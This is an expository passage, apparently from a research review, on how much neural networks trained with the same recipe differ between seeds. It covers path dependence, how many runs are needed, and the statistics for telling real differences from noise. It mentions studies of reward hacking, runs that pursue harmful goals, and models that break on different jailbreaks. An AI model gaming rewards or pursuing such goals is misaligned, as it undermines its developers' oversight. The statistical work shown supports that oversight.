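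Dodge and colleagues report that some seeds are consistently better than others. On each of four tasks, they compared the best initialization with the worst and the best data order with the worst, and all eight differences were significant (p < 0.05). But the best and worst of 25 seeds will differ by luck, because there are 300 pairs to choose from. After a strict correction, which multiplies each p-value by 300, only initialization on the paraphrase task and data order on a sentiment task stay below 0.05. Better evidence is that one initialization came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which would rarely happen by luck.

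In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical, and found that the seed could change how a model generalized. Across five runs, a vision transformer trained on squiggly outlines had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs. But one of the five runs did much worse on all three unfamiliar kinds of object. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters, two of the five runs did much worse on all three kinds it hadn't been trained on. None of the other six pairings of model and training set showed a gap between runs on all three unfamiliar kinds.

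Tartaglini and colleagues write that only the grouping of data into batches varied randomly between these runs, since the models started from fixed pretrained weights. They conclude that the order of examples determines whether a model finds the general rule. However, they also attached a new classification layer to each model, and unless that layer started with the same weights every time, its initialization may also have affected which models found the rule.

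Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed chance from training altogether. They trained a small image classifier to a chosen moment, made a copy, and changed the copy slightly. Then they trained both to the end with the same data in the same order. To compare the finished networks, they blended the weights θ of one with the weights θ′ of the other and measured how far the loss ℓ rose along the way. The *loss barrier* is the largest value, over all blends α between 0 and 1, of

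ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

If the loss barrier between the two networks is near zero, they lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means that training took them to different valleys.

Changing one weight at the start of training created a high barrier between the trained networks. The same small changes had far less effect when made only 0.5% of the way into training, and by halfway only very large changes, a tenth of the size of the initial weights, had any effect. Matching up the neurons didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks hadn't just learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Their internal representations also differed. However, none of these results measure goals, and networks separated by a high barrier could still make the same choices in every situation that matters.

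Branching several runs from a checkpoint partway through training saves computation, but it probably understates the spread between runs that differ from the start. The training recipe also matters, since Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Combining a longer warm-up with a wider network helped further but did not eliminate the barriers.

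Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, but more pretraining did not always increase stability. Of three fine-tuned checkpoints of a BERT model, the one with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of five tasks. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a language model with over a billion weights, less stable on mathematics problems. A fine-tuning sweep on one checkpoint therefore may not predict the spread between runs on a later one.

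### Shuffles and stages

"Data order" can mean a random shuffle or an order of stages that a developer has chosen. If two models differ only in how their data was shuffled, the difference in what they learn is part of the run-to-run variance of a single training recipe, whereas changing the order of stages changes the recipe itself. Researchers who pool shuffles with stage orders can't tell whether chance or design made their models differ.

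Brown and Young, who found that maze agents ranked objects consistently, compared agents trained in one stage with agents trained in two. Each goal was to reach an object with a particular colour (red, blue or black) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents each trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Copies then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

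Agents kept their goals from the first stage. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature, and the new one gained much less. For example, when an agent trained on red diamonds went on to train on red crosses, it mostly came to value red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature. When they shared none, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

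They explain this with a small model of the agent. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and w holds ten hidden variables. The matrix S determines how readily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature changes the value of others. When the object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^−v). The model simulates each stage by moving w in whichever direction makes the agent more likely to reach the goal, and the next stage starts from the resulting w. A completed stage ends when the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ:

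w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The first part of the bracket is the value the goal still lacks. Each stage adds this shortfall and changes nothing else.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all features are equally easy to learn, none affects another, all values start at 0, and 1/τ is 2. Training on red diamonds raises the values of red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.5 each to red and cross.

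| Stages | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order determines which shape the agent prefers only when there is a shared feature. The example also reproduces how first-stage goals persist. The mechanism resembles gradient starvation, since an agent that already succeeds by using one feature has little to gain from learning others.

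Brown and Young fitted the full model, with 57 parameters, to these agents and 190 others that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. They measured error by how far the predicted choices diverged from the observed ones. The full model's error was 0.1513, compared with 0.3679 for guessing. A version given only the last stage scored 0.2041, and a version given both stages but not their order scored 0.1534. So the earlier goal matters, but including the order of the goals improves predictions only slightly on average. In a harder test, they fitted the models to single-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage ones. There, ignoring order raised the error more, from 0.1851 to 0.2018.

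The average understates how much order can matter. It includes single-stage agents, which have no training order, and the goals had no feature in common in 48 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture order effects.

Each pipeline also had only one seed. Brown and Young point out that the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents. But the difference between a single pair of reversed pipelines could still be partly or wholly due to chance. The study also provides no measure of how much two agents from the same pipeline would differ.

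Siboni and Rostami did repeat their runs when they tested order in language models. They fine-tuned models on two types of question in consecutive blocks, using the same examples in both orders with three seeds each, and tested them on a third type. Including shuffled runs for comparison, the experiment took 99 runs. In one case, they trained models on definitions and critiques of research methods, then tested them on questions that require combining two pieces of evidence. Putting definitions last raised accuracy by 8.2, 9.6 and 9.6 points in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

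They had predicted such an effect whenever the more helpful type came last. They recorded this prediction in advance for five pairs of types, and only that pair confirmed it. Three pairs showed no clear effect, and in the fifth, putting the more helpful type first did better by 5.5 points. So a developer can't yet predict which order will be better from how useful each type is. Two solid blocks are also the most extreme arrangement possible, and Siboni and Rostami expect finer mixing to have smaller effects. These results cover only accuracy, so whether block order changes a language model's goals remains open.

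An earlier training stage can shape later learning without affecting the scores in between. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents fine-tuned to predict only their own actions with agents fine-tuned to also predict what the environment would return. Both kinds had similar benchmark scores after fine-tuning, and at 4 billion parameters they began reinforcement learning with similar reward. Under the same reinforcement learning procedure, the agents that had learned to predict the environment finished with higher reward, and their choices were still becoming more varied late in training.

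### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence* is the degree to which small differences during training change how the final model generalizes. If it is high, developers can learn a good deal about the finished model by checking for bad goals halfway through training, and an early correction is likely to last. But a developer who copies another's recipe with small changes may get a model with different goals. If path dependence is low, the final model depends mainly on the data, the architecture and the optimiser, so copying is safer, but later training may undo an early correction.

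The argument for high path dependence is that rules compete during training. When several rules fit the data equally well, the first to become useful removes the pressure to learn the rest. A rule with many parts is especially disadvantaged if no part helps until all are in place. The split among Tartaglini and colleagues' image models and the persistence of first goals in the maze agents are both consistent with this.

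The opposing case starts from the fact that repeated training runs reach almost the same score. Language models of many sizes also form *induction heads*, circuits that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text, at about the same point in training. In *grokking*, a network that has memorized its examples abruptly switches to a general rule, and the structures that supported memorizing may disappear. If the data favour one solution strongly enough, every run may reach it, even if by different routes. High loss barriers don't rule this out, because they are measured only along the straight line between two networks' weights. Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that curved paths of low loss connect most or all solutions.

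Reproducible scores are weak evidence that training is path-independent, since an underspecified recipe produces them too. Induction heads are better evidence, but training strongly favors them because they are very useful for predicting text, and it has no similar pressure to favor one of two goals that earn the same reward. Path-independence is also harder to show than path-dependence. One reliable difference between runs shows that a training process is path-dependent in some respect, whereas showing that it isn't would require two models to be equivalent on practically every input.

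Path dependence probably varies with the training recipe, as Kwok and colleagues' results on warm-up and width suggest, so developers may be able to raise or lower it deliberately. The term also covers several properties, and a recipe can have one without another. For example, a recipe might give the same goal with every seed, as CoinRun's mostly did, but a different goal if its training stages were reordered. A seed sweep tests only for differences between seeds. If experimenters save checkpoints during the sweep and run the stress test on each, they can also use the same runs to find how early in training the final behaviour becomes predictable.

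## How many runs are needed, and how to separate real differences from noise

Suppose a researcher trains four agents with different seeds, tests each one in 100 mazes and counts how often it picks a key over a chest. The agents pick the key 50% of the time on average, and their four rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

The 400 choices come in batches of 100, and each batch reflects what one agent learned, so the researcher has sampled the recipe only four times. The four rates give that average a standard error of 8/√4 = 4 points, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval reaches 12.7 points either side. Treating the 400 choices as independent would give a standard error of √(0.25/400) = 2.5 points and an interval of only 4.9 points either side. The unit of analysis for a claim about a recipe is therefore the run, however many questions each model answers.

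Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured how much this matters for image generators. They trained 25 networks with one recipe, had each generate ten sets of images, and scored every set by its statistical distance from real photographs. The networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.44, while sets from a single network had one of only 0.14. Generating ten times as many sets would make each network's average about three times as precise, but it would leave the spread between networks as it was. (Their results also qualify the finding that any tiny disturbance sets off the full variation between runs. When they fixed every seed and left only hardware rounding to vary, the standard deviation between networks fell to 0.05.)

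Checkpoints from one run don't count as extra runs either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the run they came from and adjusts its standard errors accordingly.

### Subtracting the measurement noise

The four agents probably differ by less than 8 points, because 100 mazes give only a rough measure of each agent's rate. An agent that picks the key half the time in the long run will rarely pick it exactly 50 times in 100. If p is the average rate and each run gets m independent trials, then

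observed variance ≈ real variance + p(1 − p)/m.

In the example, the observed variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, and noise contributes 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025 of it. That leaves 0.0039, so the real standard deviation between runs is √0.0039 ≈ 0.062, or about 6 points. Noise makes up 39% of the observed variance.

Knopov and Shvai (2026) derive a split of this kind in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They conclude that a larger test reduces only the noise, so more runs are needed to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the seed. In the example, testing each agent on 1,000 mazes instead of 100 lowers the standard error of the average from 4.0 points to 3.2, and unlimited mazes would lower it only to 3.1. Training eight agents and testing each on 100 mazes lowers it to 2.8.

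The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which means the runs differ no more than they would from noise alone. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of methods for evolving better AI agents, reports such results as zero. This happened in 9 of its 117 configurations, most of which had eight runs. A zero from eight runs is weak evidence that the recipe always gives the same result, particularly if the test was noisy.

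The formula assumes that every run gets its own random sample of trials. Researchers usually give all runs the same questions instead, and then p(1 − p)/m can badly overstate the noise. Imagine a test on which every model gets the same half of the questions right. Its average score is 0.5, so the formula predicts noise, but the score never changes from run to run. For a fixed test the noise has to be worked out question by question:

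noise variance = (1/m²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of runs that get question i wrong. Questions that all the runs answer alike add nothing. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, subtracts this quantity from the observed variance and multiplies the result by m/(m − 1) to estimate the real variance. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of 10,000 small photographs, p(1 − p)/m was about 2.5 times the entire observed variance, so subtracting it would have left a negative number whatever the real differences were.

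An agent that samples its actions can get different results each time it tries the same map. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares reinforcement-learning agents with and without memory, allows for this variation, as well as for maps that are harder for every agent and maps that happen to suit a particular agent. The experimenter has to run each agent on each map more than once to tell a lucky attempt from a map that suits the agent.

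### Are lucky seeds really better?

Jordan used these tools to argue that most variation between runs is harmless. In the main experiment, Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same recipe. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, a gap that would look like progress in a research paper.

Jordan then split the test photographs into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, and the single best run was not above average there. The networks' errors on different photographs were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognized one particular photograph and 60.7% recognized another. If the two were independent, 21.97% of the networks would recognize both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Independent errors would give the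 runs' scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan estimates that the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Rerunning this recipe many times and keeping the best scorer therefore mostly overfits the test.

Fine-tuning gave a mixed picture. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases.

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation |
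|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

For BERT-base, the seeds that scored in the top 15% on the validation questions scored only 0.09 points above average on the test questions. For BERT-large, nearly all of the spread between seeds was real, and the real variance was about 100 times that of BERT-base. Dodge and colleagues used BERT-large, so they were right that rerunning it and picking the best result improves performance.

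The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how much they really differed on five test sets.

| Test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
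| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The last three sets differ from the training photographs by design. The real variance was more than 50 times as large on sketches as on the validation photographs. Runs that did well on sketches also tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, but they had no detectable advantage on ObjectNet. So no seed was robust in general, at least among these networks.

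Jordan's argument is convincing when a stable recipe is trained to convergence and the measure is average accuracy on data like the training data. It no longer holds if training stops early. After four passes through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 64, the real standard deviation across runs was 0.52 points out of an observed 0.56.

Jordan's result doesn't settle how runs behave on a stress test, and his mathematics helps explain why. The real variance of a score equals the average covariance between a model's errors on two randomly chosen questions. In a varied set of photographs, a mistake on one hardly affects the chance of a mistake on another, so the average is close to zero. A stress test for objectives repeats much the same choice. An agent that goes for the key in one maze will probably go for it in the next, so the average covariance is higher. In the extreme case, where half the runs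 always choose the key and half always choose the chest, the covariance between any two trials is 0.25 and the standard deviation between runs is 50 points. All of those runs could have the same held-out score.

### Comparing two recipes

To tell whether a change to a training recipe alters what models learn, a researcher has to compare several runs of each version. The number needed depends on the standard deviation between runs, and a handful of runs gives a very poor estimate of it.

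Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned an open language model to reason in Greek. They first compared recipes using one run each, then retrained one recipe with two more seeds. The three models trained with that recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

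For a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2[(1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ]²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The three scores give σ ≈ 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. But three runs leave σ itself almost unknown, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At those two extremes, the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per recipe or about 400. Knopov and Shvai recommend planning from an upper confidence bound on the variance in the pilot runs, since their experiments suggest that the plain estimate too often leads to studies that are too small.

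The pilot also has to measure the behaviour in question, because a recipe that gives consistent results on one measure can vary widely on another. In the same three Greek models, reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers that missed the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%.

A *permutation test* doesn't assume anything about the shape of the spread. The researcher pools the runs from both recipes, divides them into two groups in every possible way, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real ones did. With three runs per recipe, there are only 20 ways to divide them. Even if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other, two of the 20 divisions are that extreme (one in each direction), so p can't fall below 0.10.

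| Runs per recipe | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one (95% interval) | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | practically 0 |

The intervals in the middle column assume that results follow a bell curve. With four runs per recipe, p falls below 0.05 only if every run of one recipe scores higher than every run of the other. A researcher who tests five behaviours and corrects for multiple tests can't reach significance even then. This limits what studies of reward hacking with four or five runs per condition can establish by this method. One accuracy effect in the Greek study did remain significant after correction, a 6.9-point effect of a second training phase that Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from 15 separately trained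 models (p = 0.0008).

Many papers instead compare one model from each recipe and report only the uncertainty from the test questions. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated what happens to such claims in medical imaging when seeds matter too. They started from an existing method for calculating the probability that the apparent winner is really no better, and added a seed variance for each model:

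SE² = SE²_test + δ_A² + δ_B²

With δ = 1 point for both models, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points even with an unlimited test set. The observed difference must then exceed 1.645 × 1.4 ≈ 2.3 points to keep the probability of a false claim below 5%. In the simulation, the required difference was more than 3 points with realistic test sets, and even a 6-point lead wasn't enough for classifiers tested on fewer than 300 cases.

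Sanchez and colleagues took the 1-point figure from earlier studies with spreads of 0.2 to 2.4 points on test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Jordan's results suggest that much of such a spread may be measurement noise, and Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the problem for large test sets. The seed terms belong only in claims about training recipes, because a hospital choosing between two finished models, for example, doesn't need to know how a retrained one would have done.

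A non-significant difference doesn't show that two recipes give the same result, because there may have been too few runs to detect a difference. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. In an earlier study, Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each. Their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were within 0.006 of each other, but the test couldn't confirm that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. Given the spread between those runs, the study had only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have taken 12 runs of each. For maze agents with an observed spread of 8 points, confirming that two recipes produce key rates within 10 points of each other would also take about a dozen agents per recipe.

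### Rare outcomes

An outcome can matter even if few runs produce it, for instance if it is the pursuit of a harmful goal. When a fraction p of runs have the outcome, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | about 1,530 |

The same formula also gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures. If 26% of runs went wrong, ten runs would still all come out clean about 5% of the time, so ten clean runs only rule out rates above about 26% at the usual 95% level. For larger sweeps of n runs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

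Even a sweep of 512 reinforcement-learning agents has only a 63% chance of containing an outcome that occurs, on average, once in 512 runs. If exactly one of the 512 agents does something unusual, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. One such agent is enough to show that the training recipe can produce the behaviour, but too few to estimate precisely how often it does.

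Large sweeps also produce outliers by chance. Among 512 agents that all choose the key half the time in the long run, the highest rate of choosing it over 100 mazes will typically be about 65%. A researcher who finds an outlier should retest that agent on new mazes before trying to explain the result.

### When runs fall into two groups

A mean and standard deviation describe a set of runs well if most of the runs lie near the mean. If half the runs choose the key 95% of the time and the other half choose it 5% of the time, the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 45 points, but no run is near the mean.

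Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training small language models from hundreds of seeds. In one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two peaks, one for runs that had learned a method that works on longer numbers and one for runs that had not.

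This could explain some of the sudden gains reported as language models grow. Developers usually train one model per size. If the model at one size comes from the low peak and the next from the high peak, the ability seems to appear all at once. In the addition experiments, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. On a similar counting task, the researchers could pick out one seed whose results jumped suddenly with size and another whose results improved smoothly.

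Some of the suddenness remained, because the high peak still appeared abruptly once the model was large enough. No addition model succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer. Zhao and colleagues think the peak appears at the smallest size that can learn the task. Most runs learn it only at a much larger size.

All-or-nothing scoring could have created the two peaks, since one wrong digit makes the whole sum count as wrong. The researchers also looked at the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously, and the runs still formed two clusters.

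A grammar task is closer to the problem of learned objectives. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. On sentences where the rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the other scores 0%. Among 80 six-layer models trained on one mixture of sentences, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models trained on the same mixture clustered around 70%, apparently because they followed neither rule consistently. From the mean alone, a reader couldn't tell a recipe whose models all score about 70% from one whose models score 100% in seven runs out of ten and 0% in the rest.

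Zhao and colleagues also found two groups of runs when they tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, on multiple-choice questions. They did 80 runs, each time resetting the model's last attention layer and output layer to random values and then training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some runs stayed near 0% accuracy because they never learned the answer format, and the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The groups also showed up in the loss. *Hartigan's dip test*, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). This is weaker evidence about large models than full retraining would be, because all 80 runs started with most of their weights from the same pretraining run.

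When runs may fall into groups, plotting every run and reporting the share in each group, with an interval, is better than relying on a mean. The sample sizes for rare outcomes then apply to the smaller group. If that group contains 20% of runs, a sweep of five will miss it about a third of the time. The Greek models may fall into two groups, since two scored near 76 and one near 69. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that roughly one run in three collapses, but one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 91%.

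### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Two models can refuse the same share of harmful requests but refuse different ones. To check, a researcher can estimate each model's refusal rate on every prompt and correlate the two lists. Sampling noise pulls this correlation towards zero, so it will be below 1 even for two identical models.

*Spearman's correction* estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

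r_true ≈ r_observed / √(ρ_A ρ_B)

Here ρ is a list's *reliability*, the share of its variation between prompts that is real. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used the correction on models that had each answered every prompt 20 times. They estimated reliability by correlating the rates from a model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered ones. Each half has ten answers per prompt, so the correlation h between the halves understates the reliability of the rates from all 20 answers. That reliability is 2h/(1 + h).

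Suppose h is 0.80 for both models. The reliability of the full lists is then 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.72 between the models by this reliability gives 0.72/0.89 ≈ 0.81. The models really do differ in which prompts they refuse, but noise made the difference look larger than it is.

The correction can give impossible values when reliability is low. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.05, an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes 2. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard images are to learn, using two training seeds. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 image classes. They suggest correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds. In simulations with 500 items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With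 50 items and low reliability, the rule usually led to no correction.

Spearman's formula also needs the errors in the two lists to be independent. Sampling errors are independent when the answers are sampled separately, but an automated judge's errors may not be, because the judge can make the same mistake about similar answers from both models and so inflate the correlation. Two models can also behave differently despite a corrected correlation of 1. For example, one could refuse every prompt exactly 20 percentage points more often than the other.

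## How much image and text classifiers differ between runs

Two classifiers trained with the same recipe can differ in how often they make mistakes or in the rules they follow. If they follow different rules, someone who knew those rules could predict where their answers will diverge. Only a difference in rules resembles a difference in objectives. The early seed sweeps on classifiers found both kinds of difference, and it is often hard to tell which one explains a given spread in results.

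### Damaged photographs and unfamiliar cameras

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, varying only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), from one checkpoint pretrained on about 300 million images. The BiT copies differed in their fine-tuning seed and in the distribution that supplied their new initial weights.

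The researchers then tested both groups on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
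| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50 runs typically scored between 17% and 22% on pixelated photographs. The standard deviation across runs was 2.4 points, of which sampling noise would account for at most 0.18, given 50,000 photographs. A run's score on one kind of damage was only weakly related to its scores on other kinds and on undamaged photographs.

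D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the spread was larger than if errors fell on the models at random. It was significantly larger on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p < 0.001 for BiT) but not on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.20 and 0.47, respectively). Jordan's later sweep of 1,000 networks supports both findings.

These results are all error rates, and the researchers didn't identify any rule that the runs good at pixelation followed and the others didn't. Their disagreement figures are weaker evidence of such a difference than they first appear. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet ones, but they were also wrong about three times as often on ObjectNet, which gave them more chances to disagree. The ratio of disagreements to errors rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

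The medical cases are smaller, with ten fine-tuned models each. In one, the models detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type, which suggests that they processed the images differently.

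The other set classified skin conditions. Accuracy varied more than sampling noise would explain for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is about 11%, so this is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

### Gender stereotypes and the pretraining seed

With text, researchers can test for a particular association, such as the one between gender and occupation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times per task. In one task, the model had to decide which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. The wording of the test sentences settles the answer, but a model may also rely on stereotypes, for instance by matching "she" with a nurse. The researchers measured how strongly the models did this for many occupations and correlated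 the results with the share of US workers in each occupation who are women.

The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models that all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. For comparison, earlier work found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model. In a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some of this spread came from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues report the ratio F of the variance between pretraining runs to the variance within them, which was 7.9 for pronouns and 9.7 for sentence similarity. With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretraining run, the share of variance due to the pretraining seed is roughly

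(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20),

or 26% for pronouns and 30% for sentence similarity. Five pretraining runs are too few to fix these shares precisely.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the smaller BERT-base 25 times, varying the initial weights and the data order. They froze each model and trained five small pronoun-resolving networks on top of it. Accuracy stayed at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. The small networks caused some of that variation, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. Someone who studied only one checkpoint might have concluded that BERT hardly uses this stereotype or that it relies on it heavily.

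Sellam and colleagues also used the 25 models to better test a remedy. They continued to pretrain each model on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she", and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. To find out whether such a change would hold for other seeds and test questions, they introduced the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the questions with replacement and recalculates the difference. The p-value, which is the share of 1,000 draws in which the difference had the wrong sign, was 0.001.

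Pretraining from scratch on the swapped text seemed to work better still, with a correlation of 0.19, but the difference from continued pretraining was not significant (p = 0.13). Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005. The test covers just 60 occupations, and when a stress test is small, even a large seed sweep can make a result look more certain than it is.

The models in both studies relied on the same association to different degrees. This difference is more informative than a difference in error rate because it predicts which sentences a model will get wrong, but it doesn't separate the models into groups that follow different rules.

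### A shortcut based on shared words

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a wide spread in how models handle grammar. They fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the examples. On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

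A model can do well on MNLI by answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever every word of the second also appears in the first. This shortcut fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a set of pairs built to expose this shortcut and two others. The table shows accuracy on five kinds of pair in which the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Guessing would score 50%.

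| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The guest beside the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors met the author who the judge advised. → The author met the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
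| Conjunction | The nurses met the athlete and the judge. → The athlete met the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the guard. → The student stopped the guard. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

All 100 models failed on the passives, so runs can agree and still be wrong. Every run of the skin-lesion recipe would likewise rely on ink. On the other four kinds, results varied greatly with the seed.

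All the models seem to have relied on the shortcut, though to varying degrees. The best one scored only 55% across all five kinds of pair. It wasn't guessing, because even the worst model scored 93% on word-overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well might increase the spread. D'Amour and colleagues later found that the pretraining seed affected HANS scores in their 100 BERT-large models. Those models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out MNLI pairs, and their ranking on MNLI was almost unrelated to their ranking on HANS (rank correlation 0.07).

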